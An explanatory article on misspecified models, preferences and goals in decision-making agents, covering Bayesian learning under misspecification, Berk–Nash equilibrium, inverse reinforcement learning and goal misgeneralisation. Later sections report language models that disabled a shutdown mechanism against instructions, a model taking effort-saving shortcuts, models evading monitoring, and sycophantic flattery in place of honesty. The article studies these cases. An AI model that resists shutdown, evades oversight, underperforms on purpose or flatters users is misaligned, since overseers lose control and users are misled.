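# Misspecified models, preferences and goals in decision-making agents

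## What it means for a model, a preference or a goal to be misspecified

A model is misspecified when the truth lies outside what it can represent. In statistics, the textbook case is a family of curves that doesn't include the one that produced the data. A decision-making agent, whether a person or an AI system, can face the same problem in three places. The agent's model of the world may leave out how the world really works. An observer trying to learn the agent's preferences may be wrong about how preferences lead to behaviour. And the objective a designer gives the agent may not be the one the designer wants.

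A single example can show a misspecified model, preference and goal. A person walks to a café, wrongly believing that it is open. An observer who assumes that the person knew it was closed infers a preference for walking, since the person could not have expected to get a drink. An engineer accepts that inference and builds an assistant with the goal of maximising the person's walks. The closed café comes from Steinhardt and Evans, who used it to warn AI researchers about inferring human values from behaviour.

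### Beliefs, rewards and policies

An agent here has beliefs about what its actions lead to, a reward function that scores each step of its behaviour, and a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The usual way to put these together is a Markov decision process (MDP). As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The discount rate makes later rewards count for less. The return of a whole course of events is

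$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that $R$ gives for step $t$. An optimal policy makes the expected return as large as possible.

The café trip is a very small MDP. The walker starts at home and can stay or walk. Staying gives a reward of 0 and ends the afternoon. Walking gives a reward of −2 and leads either to an open café, where the walker buys a drink for a reward of 10, or to a locked door, where the afternoon ends with no further reward. If the café is open with probability $p$ and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected value of walking is $-2 + 0.9 \times 10p = 9p - 2$, so the walker should set out whenever $p$ is above 2/9, or about 22%.

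The walker learns $p$ from experience by Bayesian updating. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each. After an observation, it multiplies each probability by how likely that hypothesis made the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the walker gives 80% to "open nine days in ten" and 20% to "shut for good". The chance of a drink is then 72% and walking is worth 4.48, so the walker goes. A locked door is ten times as likely if the café has shut for good, so finding one lowers the 80% to about 29%. The chance of a drink is now 26%, just enough to justify another trip. A second locked door lowers the probability of "open nine days in ten" to 4%, and the walker stays at home.

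This walker held a wrong belief for two afternoons and then dropped it. This was an ordinary error, because the truth was among the walker's hypotheses from the start.

### When the truth is not on the list

The result is different if the café has shut for good but the walker's list has only two hypotheses, "open nine days in ten" and "open five days in ten". Each locked door shifts probability towards five in ten, which fits the evidence less badly, until that hypothesis has nearly all the probability. A walk is worth 2.5 under that hypothesis, so the walker sets out every day, for ever. No number of locked doors can move probability to a hypothesis that isn't on the list, so the walker never concludes that the café has closed.

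This is misspecification. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, state it in terms of sets: the learner works with one class of hypotheses, while the process that generates the data belongs to a broader class and may lie outside the learner's. To say how far outside, theorists use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $Q(y|a)$ for the true probability of consequence $y$ after action $a$, and $Q_\theta(y|a)$ for the probability under hypothesis $\theta$. With a countable number of possible consequences,

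$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q_\theta) = \sum_y Q(y|a) \ln \frac{Q(y|a)}{Q_\theta(y|a)}.$$

This is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with $Q_\theta$ when $Q$ is true. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. At the closed café, a locked door is certain. "Five in ten" gives it probability 0.5 and so loses $\ln 2$, about 0.69, on every trip, while "nine in ten" gives it 0.1 and loses $\ln 10$, about 2.30. "Five in ten" therefore has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and this Bayesian walker ends up believing it. It is the best-fitting hypothesis but still a very poor one, since it gives ten locked doors in a row a probability of about one in a thousand.

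*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calls an acting agent's model misspecified if, for some action, the smallest KL divergence that any hypothesis can reach is above zero. For the walker, this minimum is 0.69. The action matters because an agent's actions determine what data it sees. The paper describes a loop in which the policy generates data, the data shape the belief, and the belief determines the next policy. For example, a walker who has given up on the café and stays at home will not find out if it reopens.

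A real person would think of the missing possibility after a week or so. One reader of Jacob Steinhardt's essay on misspecification objected more generally that a capable enough learner will keep trying new families of hypotheses until one fits. That is surely right for cafés but much less convincing for models of people. Another reader wondered whether a well-specified model of a human would have to include every neuron, and Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to remove all misspecification from a model of how human preferences produce behaviour.

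### Noise, scarce data and underdetermination

A model can make a bad prediction without being misspecified. If the café opens nine days in ten and the walker knows this, finding the door locked is bad luck. The walker's model was correct, because it included the one-in-ten chance that the café would be closed.

Misspecification can be hard to tell from a shortage of data, because both leave an agent with wrong estimates, but more data fix only the shortage. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. For $y = x^2$, the best-fitting line has slope 1 if the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 5 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 3. More points from the same ranges would not bring the two lines closer. More data do cure overfitting, in which noise drives the estimate because there are too few data for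 the complexity of the model.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) works through two cases of misspecification in linear regression. An agent whose prior has the wrong mean starts with a large error that shrinks towards zero as data arrive, but an agent whose model lacks one relevant feature always keeps some error. Wrong assumptions about noise can also cause lasting error. In an example from *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022), the noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and the model assumes noise of another shape. Even unlimited data would not make the predicted distribution match the true one.

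In underdetermination, by contrast, the truth is on the list, but so are other hypotheses that fit all possible data equally well. Suppose an observer assumes that the walker acts optimally. A walker who values a drink at 10 and a walk at −2 then behaves exactly like one who values them at 20 and −4, so the observer can never tell them apart by watching. This ambiguity is harmless because both reward functions rank every plan in the same order, but other ambiguities are not. Skalse and Abate show that, for the usual models of behaviour, the remaining ambiguity does no damage while the inferred reward function is used in the environment where the observer learned it, but good results are not guaranteed in a new one.

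A misspecified model can still predict well. Suppose the café opens seven days in ten, and the walker's hypotheses are still that it opens nine days in ten or five in ten. Both are false, but an equal blend of them gives the correct probability. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) covers learners that can settle on such a blend. They predict as well as possible but cannot identify the true process, because it is not among their hypotheses.

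### The three places

The walker's own error is in their world model, and a lot of odd human behaviour has the same source. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) cite people who skid on icy roads, and a classic finding that people ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how a projectile will move. They propose that actions which look poor in the real world may be close to optimal in the world as the person imagines it.

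The observer's error sits in a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, cannot start without one. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which an agent picks actions with probability rising exponentially in their value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp \beta Q^\star(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp \beta Q^\star(s,a')},$$

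where $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The larger $\beta$ is, the fewer mistakes the agent makes.

In a numerical version of the café example, the observer, with $\beta = 1$, gives even odds to two reward functions. Under thirst, a walk is worth −2 and a drink 10. Under love of walking, a walk is worth +2 and a drink 0. The observer knows that the café has shut and assumes that the walker knows it too. On that assumption, a thirsty walker would set out only 12% of the time, by mistake, and a walker who loves walking would set out 88% of the time. The observer therefore puts 88% on love of walking after one walk and 98% after two. An observer who allowed for the walker's 72% confidence in getting a drink would put 53% on thirst after one walk, close to the original even odds, because one walk is weak evidence for either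 reward function.

The observer can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the reward. If the observer could choose any value for a walk, 4.48 would match the walker's behaviour that first afternoon exactly, but the reward function would be entirely wrong. The observer has misspecified the link between reward and behaviour, and nobody observes the reward, so the error can go undetected. Steinhardt points out that when economists model consumers, calling a hidden variable "the utility function" does not make it one.

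The assistant's error is in its objective. The true reward is what the person wants, which is drinks minus the effort of fetching them. The proxy reward, which the assistant maximises instead, is the number of walks. Two trips a day to the closed café score 2 on the proxy and −4 on the true reward. The assistant may know that the café has shut and that the person comes home cross, but this knowledge does not help, because its objective is fixed, like a hypothesis set with a single member, and no evidence can change it. There is a separate theory of when optimising a proxy does harm, and how much.

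Goal misgeneralisation can look just like the result of a wrong objective, even though the designer specified the reward correctly. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is a video-game agent that earns reward only for collecting a coin. During training the coin is at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignores it and runs capably to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure by the agent's behaviour in a new situation, where it has the abilities needed for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal instead. This definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want anything, and it excludes agents that simply get stuck or act aimlessly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that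 a designer can also make both errors at once, by specifying the goal imperfectly and then training an agent that generalises badly even from that.

### Wrong belief or different goal

The walker's false belief is hard to tell from a taste for walking because behaviour depends on both beliefs and rewards, and an observer sees only the behaviour. A walker who thinks the café has a 72% chance of being open and values a drink at 10 assigns the trip a value of 4.48. So does a walker who thinks the chance is 90% and values a drink at 8, and so does one who knows that the café has shut but values the walk itself at 4.48. All three have the same policy in this MDP.

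*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour without assumptions that the behaviour itself cannot supply. The paper models a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases and false beliefs. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because the explanation that a person competently pursues a reward is about as simple as the explanation that the person has the opposite reward and always acts against it.

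People routinely consider what someone believed when they infer what that person wanted. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed 40 people a map of someone's roundabout route to a vegetarian café. A noodle shop on the map was closed, and the subjects did not know whether the walker knew this. Asked to explain the route, many supposed that the walker had wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. In the paper's statistical model, inferences about the walker's beliefs and preferences depend on each other. The route is good evidence that the walker likes noodles if the walker firmly believed the shop was open, but otherwise it gives no information about a liking for noodles.

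We can settle such a case by changing what the agent knows, but not by observing more of the same behaviour. If the walker learns that the café has closed, they will stay at home if they wanted a drink and go out anyway if they love walking. Researchers now run tests of roughly this kind on language models. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* distinguishes a *mistake*, where an AI system causes harm without realising it, from *misalignment*, where the system knew that it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. One of its ten examples concerns models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths, which suggests that what looked like self-preservation was confusion about the task.

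The answer matters because the remedies differ. If a model deletes its own monitoring code out of confusion, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough, but a model that means to escape oversight will work around the filter.

Some cases remain unclear even after much investigation. *Model Incrimination* studies six environments in which models behave worryingly. Because a model's reasons can't be observed directly, the paper looks for agreement between independent experiments. It concludes that one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, takes shortcuts because of a real disposition towards less effort. It is less clear whether the model believes it is going against the user's wishes. The paper found no evidence that it does, but the tests had confounds that could not be removed.

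## What an agent with a wrong model comes to believe and do

A learner with a misspecified model usually grows more and more confident in whichever of its hypotheses fits the data best, even if that hypothesis fits badly. The walker, for example, became almost certain that the closed café opened five days in ten. When a learner also acts, its actions can produce data that seem to confirm its wrong belief.

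### Settling on the best-fitting hypothesis

The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian learner with a misspecified model still comes to put almost all its probability on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a modern version. Suppose that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the prior neglects no part of the hypothesis set, and that some technical conditions hold. Take any closed set $C$ of hypotheses that leaves out the best-fitting ones, and let $\rho$ be the gap between the smallest KL divergence in $C$ and the smallest in the whole model. After $t$ observations,

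$$P(C \mid y_1, \dots, y_t) \le L\, e^{-t(\rho - o(1))},$$

where $L$ is a constant and $o(1)$ stands for a term that shrinks to zero.

The proof uses the law of large numbers. After $t$ Bayesian updates, the weight of hypothesis $\theta$ is roughly proportional to $\exp(-t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q_\theta))$, so even a slight difference in fit compounds until the best-fitting hypothesis has nearly all the weight. Doing without priors doesn't help, because the maximum-likelihood estimate that statisticians usually use instead converges to the same hypothesis, as Halbert White showed in 1982.

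A coin makes the speed of this plain. Suppose that a coin is fair, but the learner thinks that its chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6. The KL divergences are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(0.5 \,\|\, 0.6) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.020,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(0.5 \,\|\, 0.3) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.087.$$

The gap is about 0.067 per toss. Starting from even odds, the expected log-odds in favour of 0.6 after 1,000 tosses are about 67, or odds of roughly $10^{29}$ to one. Luck is unlikely to reverse this, since the standard deviation of the log-odds is only about 20.

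The learner is therefore almost certain of a false hypothesis. Anyone who checked its fit to the data would find the error, because if the chance of heads really were 0.6, 500 or fewer heads in 1,000 tosses would be about a one-in-ten-billion event. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other, and 0.3 fits even worse. Joseph Doob's classic theorem that a Bayesian's beliefs will converge doesn't help the learner either. The theorem holds with probability one according to the learner's own prior, and a misspecified learner's prior leaves out the process that actually generates the data.

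A learner's high confidence may not last. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from Berk, the coin is again fair, but the learner considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally badly. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so a surplus of just five heads gives odds of 243 to one. Over time, heads and tails each repeatedly build up leads of any size, so the learner swings for ever between near-certainty that the coin favours heads and near-certainty that it favours tails.

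### When Bayesian learning misses the best fit

Berk's theorem applies only in the limit of unlimited data and under certain technical conditions. With realistic amounts of data, Bayesian learning can do much worse than the best-fitting hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, using ordinary regression on simulated data. In the simplest case, a coin toss decides how each data point is generated. On heads, the computer picks $x$ at random between −1 and 1 and sets $y$ to noise around zero. On tails, it sets both $x$ and $y$ to zero. The learner considers polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, when about half the points have none.

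The best-fitting hypothesis is the flat line $y = 0$, which also gives the true average of $y$ at every $x$, and the prior gives flat lines substantial weight. Yet after 100 points the learner's averaged prediction was a curve that fit the noise. With uniform noise, the same learner did very well. In larger experiments with 50 or 100 candidate predictors, only four of which mattered, the learner eventually recovered. It needed far more data with 100 candidates than with 50, and the trend suggests that with an unlimited number it would never recover. Until it recovered, it also underestimated its own errors.

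The trouble comes from blending hypotheses, which also let the walker make a correct forecast from two false ones. Complicated curves that all pass close to (0, 0) and disagree elsewhere combine into a forecast that is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This forecast is closer to the real pattern of noise than any single hypothesis on the list. Bayes' rule therefore raises the probability of the complicated curves, even though they predict $y$ less well than the flat line does. Giving each observation less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes largely fixed the problem.

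It is unclear how often this happens outside simulations. Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and say the question needs further study. But their result undermines the common assumption that a Bayesian with the wrong model will at least do as well as the model allows.

### Why the best fit can be a poor basis for decisions

The best-fitting model is the one with the highest average log-likelihood, but an agent's payoff may depend on something else. Suppose the coin learner can buy tickets for 0.55 that pay 1 if the coin lands heads. The learner believes the chance of heads is 0.6, so it buys and loses 0.05 per ticket on average. A learner who believed the chance was 0.3, which fits the data much worse, would refuse and lose nothing.

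For some tasks, the best-fitting hypothesis in a wrong model is also the most useful one. Grünwald and van Ommen note that in a linear regression with a fixed noise level, the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence also has the smallest squared prediction error in the model. If the learner estimates the noise level too, the best-fitting hypothesis gives the correct average squared error for its own predictions. These guarantees don't extend to other uses, such as estimating the chance of an extreme value.

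A wrong model leads to bad decisions when it misestimates the quantity the decision depends on, and can be harmless otherwise. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014; published in *Econometrica* in 2016) gives the example of a worker who faces a progressive income tax but doesn't realise that the marginal rate rises with income. If the worker thinks that tax is proportional to income, the best-fitting rate is the average rate, which is lower than the marginal rate, so the worker works too much. If the worker instead thinks, also wrongly, that tax is a straight line with an intercept, the best-fitting slope is the true expected marginal rate at the worker's own income, so the worker chooses the right effort.

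*Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies agents in a network who are each affected by the combined influence of their neighbours. Agents who mistake this influence for a constant background end up behaving exactly as fully informed agents would, but those who attribute it to only some of their neighbours generally do not. The paper also shows how a third party could exploit such errors by slightly distorting what agents observe to steer what they do.

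### When actions shape the data

The coin comes up heads half the time whatever the learner does. A seller's data, by contrast, depend on the price the seller charges. Esponda and Pouzo describe where the resulting loop between behaviour and belief can come to rest. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of the time that the agent takes action $a$. The best-fitting hypotheses for this behaviour are

$$\Theta^*(\sigma) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_a \sigma(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot|a) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot|a)\big).$$

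The behaviour $\sigma$ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the agent could hold some belief that meets two conditions:

1. Every action that the agent takes under $\sigma$ maximises expected payoff given the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to hypotheses in $\Theta^*(\sigma)$.

A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, has the same condition on actions but requires the belief to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if such learners' behaviour settles down, it does so at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They also prove that at least one such equilibrium exists whenever the sets of possible actions and outcomes are finite, though the agent may have to randomize among several actions.

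A seller with no costs faces random demand that averages $12 - 2p$ at price $p$. Average revenue, $p(12 - 2p)$, is highest at a price of 3, where the seller sells 6 units and earns 18 on average. But the seller believes that average demand is $\theta - p$. The seller is willing to learn $\theta$ but takes it for granted that raising the price by 1 reduces average demand by 1 unit, when it really reduces it by 2.

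At price $p$ the seller sells $12 - 2p$ units on average, which matches the hypothesis $\theta = 12 - p$. A seller who believes $\theta$ maximises $p(\theta - p)$ by charging $p = \theta/2$. Together these give $p = (12 - p)/2$, so the price is 4 and $\theta$ is 8.

At this price the seller expects to sell 4 units and, on average, does. The KL divergence is zero, so no amount of further data at this price would give the seller reason to doubt the model. Revenue is 16. The seller thinks that a price of 3 would sell 5 units and bring in 15, when in fact it would sell 6 and bring in 18. The model is misspecified because no value of $\theta$ gives the right demand at every price, but it is wrong only at prices the seller doesn't charge. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, the economists' term for a steady state in which the agent's belief matches everything the agent observes.

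Starting at the ideal price would not help. Without noise, a seller who starts at 3 sells 6 units, concludes that $\theta$ is 9 and raises the price to 4.5. At that price the seller sells only 3 units and lowers the estimate, and the next three prices are about 4.13, 4.06 and 4.04.

An observer who knows the true demand curve, sees the price of 4 and assumes that the seller is behaving optimally will infer a cost that doesn't exist. With a cost of $c$ per unit, the profit $(p - c)(12 - 2p)$ is highest at $p = 3 + c/2$, so a price of 4 implies a cost of 2 per unit. Like the café observer watching the walker, this observer mistakes the effect of a false belief, here about customers, for a fact about payoffs. A pricing assistant built on this inference would keep the price at 4 and believe that it was serving the seller perfectly.

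### Behaviour that never settles

Some agents with misspecified models never settle on one action. The economist Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can keep changing its price forever, although one with a correct model would settle on the best price. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price. The monopolist believes that average demand at price $p$ is a straight line, $\alpha - \beta p$, with $\alpha$ between 33 and 40 and $\beta$ between 3 and 3.5. The line that matches average sales at both prices has $\alpha = 42$ and $\beta = 4$, and both values are outside those ranges.

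If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line is $40 - 3p$. This line predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the monopolist switches to 10. If the monopolist always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts revenue of between about 54 and 60 at the low price, compared with 20 at the high price, so the monopolist switches back to 2.

The monopolist can't keep charging either price forever, but the proportion of the time it charges each one converges. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, it charges 10 one time in 36 and 2 otherwise, and believes demand is $40 - \tfrac{10}{3}p$, so it expects either price to earn 66.7. Actual revenue is 68 at a price of 2 and 20 at a price of 10, which at these frequencies happens to average 66.7 as well. The monopolist therefore sees the average revenue it expects, even though it would earn 68 by always charging 2.

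Because behaviour may never settle, it is useful to have a way of bounding what an agent might go on doing. Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, provide one, which works by elimination:

1. Start with the set of all available actions.
2. For every possible mixture of the actions in the set, find the hypotheses that best fit the data which that mixture would produce.
3. Keep the actions that are optimal under some belief in those hypotheses, and discard the rest.
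4. Repeat with the smaller set until nothing more drops out.

An action is Berk–Nash rationalisable if it survives the repeated removal of actions that no data generated by the remaining actions could justify. The surviving actions form the largest set in which every action is justified by data that actions in the set could generate. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every action an agent takes infinitely often belongs to this set, whether or not the agent's behaviour converges. If only one action survives, behaviour converges to it. Xu and colleagues apply the same procedure to language models.

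The seller facing demand of $12 - 2p$ shows how the elimination works. Sensible prices run from 0 to 6, since nobody buys above 6. The best-fitting $\theta$ is 12 minus the average price, so it lies between 6 and 12. The seller's preferred price is half of $\theta$, so it lies between 3 and 6, and prices below 3 drop out. Repeating the argument narrows the range to 3–4.5, then to 3.75–4.5, then to 3.75–4.125. The range halves each time, shrinking toward 4, so the seller's price converges to 4 from any starting belief that rules out no value of $\theta$. The price that would earn the most, 3, drops out in the third round. For Nyarko's monopolist, neither price drops out, because each is the best response to data from the other.

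### When learning makes things worse

Learning can make things worse in many cases besides that of the seller who starts at the best price and moves to a worse one. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, identify a broad class of situations in which an overconfident person's learning is self-defeating. The person's results depend on their own ability, which they overestimate and never reconsider, and on an outside factor that they try to learn.

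In a simple example from Esponda and Pouzo's survey, with numbers added here, a worker's average output is (ability + effort) × $\theta$, where $\theta$ is the quality of the project. Effort $a$ costs $a^2/2$, so the best effort is $\theta$. The worker's ability is 1, but the worker is sure it is 2. The true $\theta$ is 2, and the worker starts out believing this.

The worker makes an effort of 2 and expects an output of 8, but gets 6. Since the worker won't question their own ability, they blame the project and lower their estimate of $\theta$ to 6/4, or 1.5. They then reduce their effort to 1.5, and output falls to 5. This is still less than the 5.25 they now expect, so they lower their estimate again, to 1.43. It eventually settles at about 1.41. By then, output minus the cost of effort has fallen from 4 to 3.83, even though the worker responded reasonably to the evidence at every step.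 The estimate keeps falling after the first step because the worker misjudges their ability but not their effort, so the less effort they make, the larger the share of the work they misjudge.

An underconfident worker, by contrast, who thinks their ability is 0.5, does better than expected, attributes this to the project and raises the estimate of $\theta$ to 2.4. The worker then puts in more effort, which makes ability matter less, and the estimate falls slightly, to 2.35. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* describes this learning as self-limiting and therefore not very harmful.

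Experience can mislead a teacher in a similar way. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo base on a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so feedback has no effect, but the instructor doesn't know about regression to the mean. If the instructor criticises everyone below average and praises the rest, the criticised students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and the praised students decline by as much. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise backfires, and starts to criticise some above-average students as well. An instructor who is less bothered by giving undeserved criticism gives more of it.

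Even a small initial error can lead an agent to a false belief. Esponda and Pouzo describe an example by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii, in which a person tries to find out how talented they are. With effort $a$, the chance of success is $a$ times talent plus a base rate for luck. Suppose the person's talent is 0.2, but they think it could be 0.2 or 0.4, and the base rate is 0.30, but they think it is 0.29. They make less effort as they become surer of their talent, since there is less to find out. At an effort of 0.05, the true chance of success is 0.31. The person would expect 0.31 if their talent were 0.4 and 0.30 if it were 0.2. So whenever they come close to accepting the truth, their effort drops to a level at which a talent of 0.4 fits their results better, and they move away from the truth again, but a belief in high talent is stable. With more than two possible levels of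 talent, beliefs converge to the highest level, whatever the true level and however small the error in the base rate.

### Whether experiments, rivals or evolution remove wrong models

A seller who is sure of the slope of demand thinks that every price is equally informative about $\theta$, and so sees no reason to give up revenue to experiment. Yet an experiment could reveal the mistake: at a price of 3, the seller would sell 6 units in a day instead of the predicted 5.

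Forcing the seller to experiment doesn't help either. Suppose the seller must charge 3 on one day in ten. The strong sales on those days look like evidence of high demand, so the estimate of $\theta$ rises to 8.07 and the price on ordinary days rises to 4.03, slightly further from the best price. Overconfident people can respond similarly. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, a laboratory test of Heidhues and colleagues' theory, found that letting biased people experiment and gather new information was ineffective and in some cases made matters worse.

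The seller needs both a more flexible model and data that can pick out the right demand line. If the seller allowed for any slope but still charged only 4, every line that predicts 4 sales at that price would fit equally well. Because of this underdetermination, the seller could go on believing the old line. A seller who allowed for any slope and also charged 3 on some days would soon find the line $12 - 2p$ and lower the price.

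A single Bayesian agent can never add a hypothesis that it has ruled out, but a population might if people with better models do better and others copy them. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) analyse this possibility. In their theory, each generation fits its models to the data that the previous generation produced, and models that lead to more successful actions become more common. They ask whether the old behaviour survives when a few agents adopt a larger set of hypotheses.

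When some agents adopt a larger set of models that includes the true process, existing behaviour can survive only if it was already optimal or self-confirming. Nyarko's monopolists, whose predictions fail at prices they actually charge, would therefore lose out to rivals with the right demand curve. The seller charging 4 would not be displaced, because a self-confirming equilibrium survives the arrival of any larger model. Agents who adopt the larger model can't explain the existing data better than the seller already does, so they may also charge 4. The exception is agents who are forced to experiment, which Fudenberg and Lanzani expect to be rare.

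A model that is less wrong but still wrong may not spread. In an example from Fudenberg and Lanzani, workers choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5 under a progressive tax. The best choice is 4, which is worth about 2.80 after tax and the cost of effort. Workers who think the tax is proportional choose 5 and get about 2.60. Some of them then realise that the tax might be progressive. But their data come from people who work at level 5, where income is close to the point at which a much higher rate begins, so they greatly overestimate how steeply the tax rises across all incomes. They cut their effort to 3 and get about 2.50. The better theory dies out because workers who adopt it do worse than those who keep the old one. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that something related may help to explain why Ptolemaic astronomy lasted for more than a thousand years, since dropping just one of its main assumptions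 didn't improve its predictions.

Wrong models are easier to displace when agents differ. In another example, a buyer doesn't realise that sellers with better goods ask for higher prices. A good is worth 1, 2 or 3 to its seller, and always 3.1 more than that to the buyer. The buyer offers 2 and gets goods worth 1.75 to their sellers on average. An offer of 3 would be better because it would raise that average to 2.17, but the buyer assumes that quality would stay the same. Since nobody offers 3, a buyer who begins to suspect a link between price and quality finds no evidence that would change their offer. If buyers' tastes vary, however, the keener ones offer 3. Buyers can then see from the data that higher offers attract better goods, and those who allow for this do better than the rest.

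All of this concerns agents who face nature alone. When agents compete with each other, a wrong model can beat a correct one. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised September 2025) shows that people with wrong models can invade a population of people who understand the game perfectly. The most effective invaders have something like an illusion of control, believing that the outcome depends only on their own actions.

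A false belief can raise a firm's profit. Suppose two firms with no costs each choose a quantity, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. If both are well informed, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm believes that its rival's output doesn't affect the price, and that the price is $\theta$ minus half its own output. It settles on an output of 6, and its well-informed rival's best response is to produce 3. The price is then 3, which is what the mistaken firm expects with $\theta = 6$. The mistaken firm earns 18 and the well-informed one earns 9. The mistaken firm gains because its false belief commits it to a high output, which leads the rival to produce less.

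A fixed wrong belief would do as well in this one market, but not necessarily across many different ones. He and Libgober give conditions under which a wrong model can displace the correct one only if it leaves its holders something to learn, because they can then adapt to each new game. They also find that people with a given wrong model may do worse than everyone else while they are rare, even against each type of opponent taken separately, but better once they are common. This can happen because they can learn more profitable beliefs from playing each other than from playing people with a different model.

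## Sycophancy and deception explained by wrong beliefs in language models

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, which is called sycophancy. The usual explanation is that training rewards it, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu and colleagues argue that a false belief can also cause it. A model may flatter users because it wrongly believes honesty would get less approval, and while it keeps flattering them, it gets no evidence to correct that belief. In the same way, the seller with the wrong demand curve never learns what a lower price would earn. The paper explains hallucination and deception similarly.

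### An agent that never tries honesty

Suppose a user has stated a false belief. The agent can flatter the user by agreeing, or be honest and correct them. Flattery wins approval with probability $p_S$ and honesty with probability $p_H$. The agent's only goal is approval. It doesn't know either probability, and its model allows only worlds in which the two add up to one, so that flattery wins approval with probability $\theta$ and honesty with probability $1 - \theta$.

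This assumption would be correct if graders always chose between a flattering answer and an honest one, since a win for either would be a loss for the other. It is usually wrong if graders rate answers one at a time, because they may like both or neither.

Let $\pi_S$ be the share of the time that the agent flatters. Leaving out terms that don't depend on $\theta$, the average KL divergence from the truth is

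$$-\big[\pi_S p_S + (1-\pi_S)(1-p_H)\big]\ln\theta \;-\; \big[\pi_S(1-p_S) + (1-\pi_S)p_H\big]\ln(1-\theta).$$

The two brackets add up to one, and an expression of the form $-a\ln\theta - (1-a)\ln(1-\theta)$ is smallest at $\theta = a$. The best-fitting hypothesis is therefore

$$\theta^* = \pi_S\, p_S + (1-\pi_S)(1-p_H).$$

$\theta^*$ is the share of all interactions that the agent counts in favour of flattery, which are those where flattery won approval or honesty failed to win it. The agent flatters if $\theta^*$ is above 0.5 and is honest if it is below.

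Take $p_S = 0.6$ and $p_H = 0.8$, so that honesty is the better choice. An agent that always flatters wins approval 60% of the time and concludes that $\theta$ is 0.6. This fits everything it observes, but it implies that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, when the real figure is 80%. An agent that is always honest thinks that flattery would win approval only 20% of the time, when the real figure is 60%, so it stays honest. For an agent that flatters a share $\pi_S$ of the time, $\theta^*$ is $0.2 + 0.4\pi_S$, which reaches 0.5 when the agent flatters 75% of the time. The evidence seems to favour flattery if the agent flatters more often than that, and honesty if it flatters less often.

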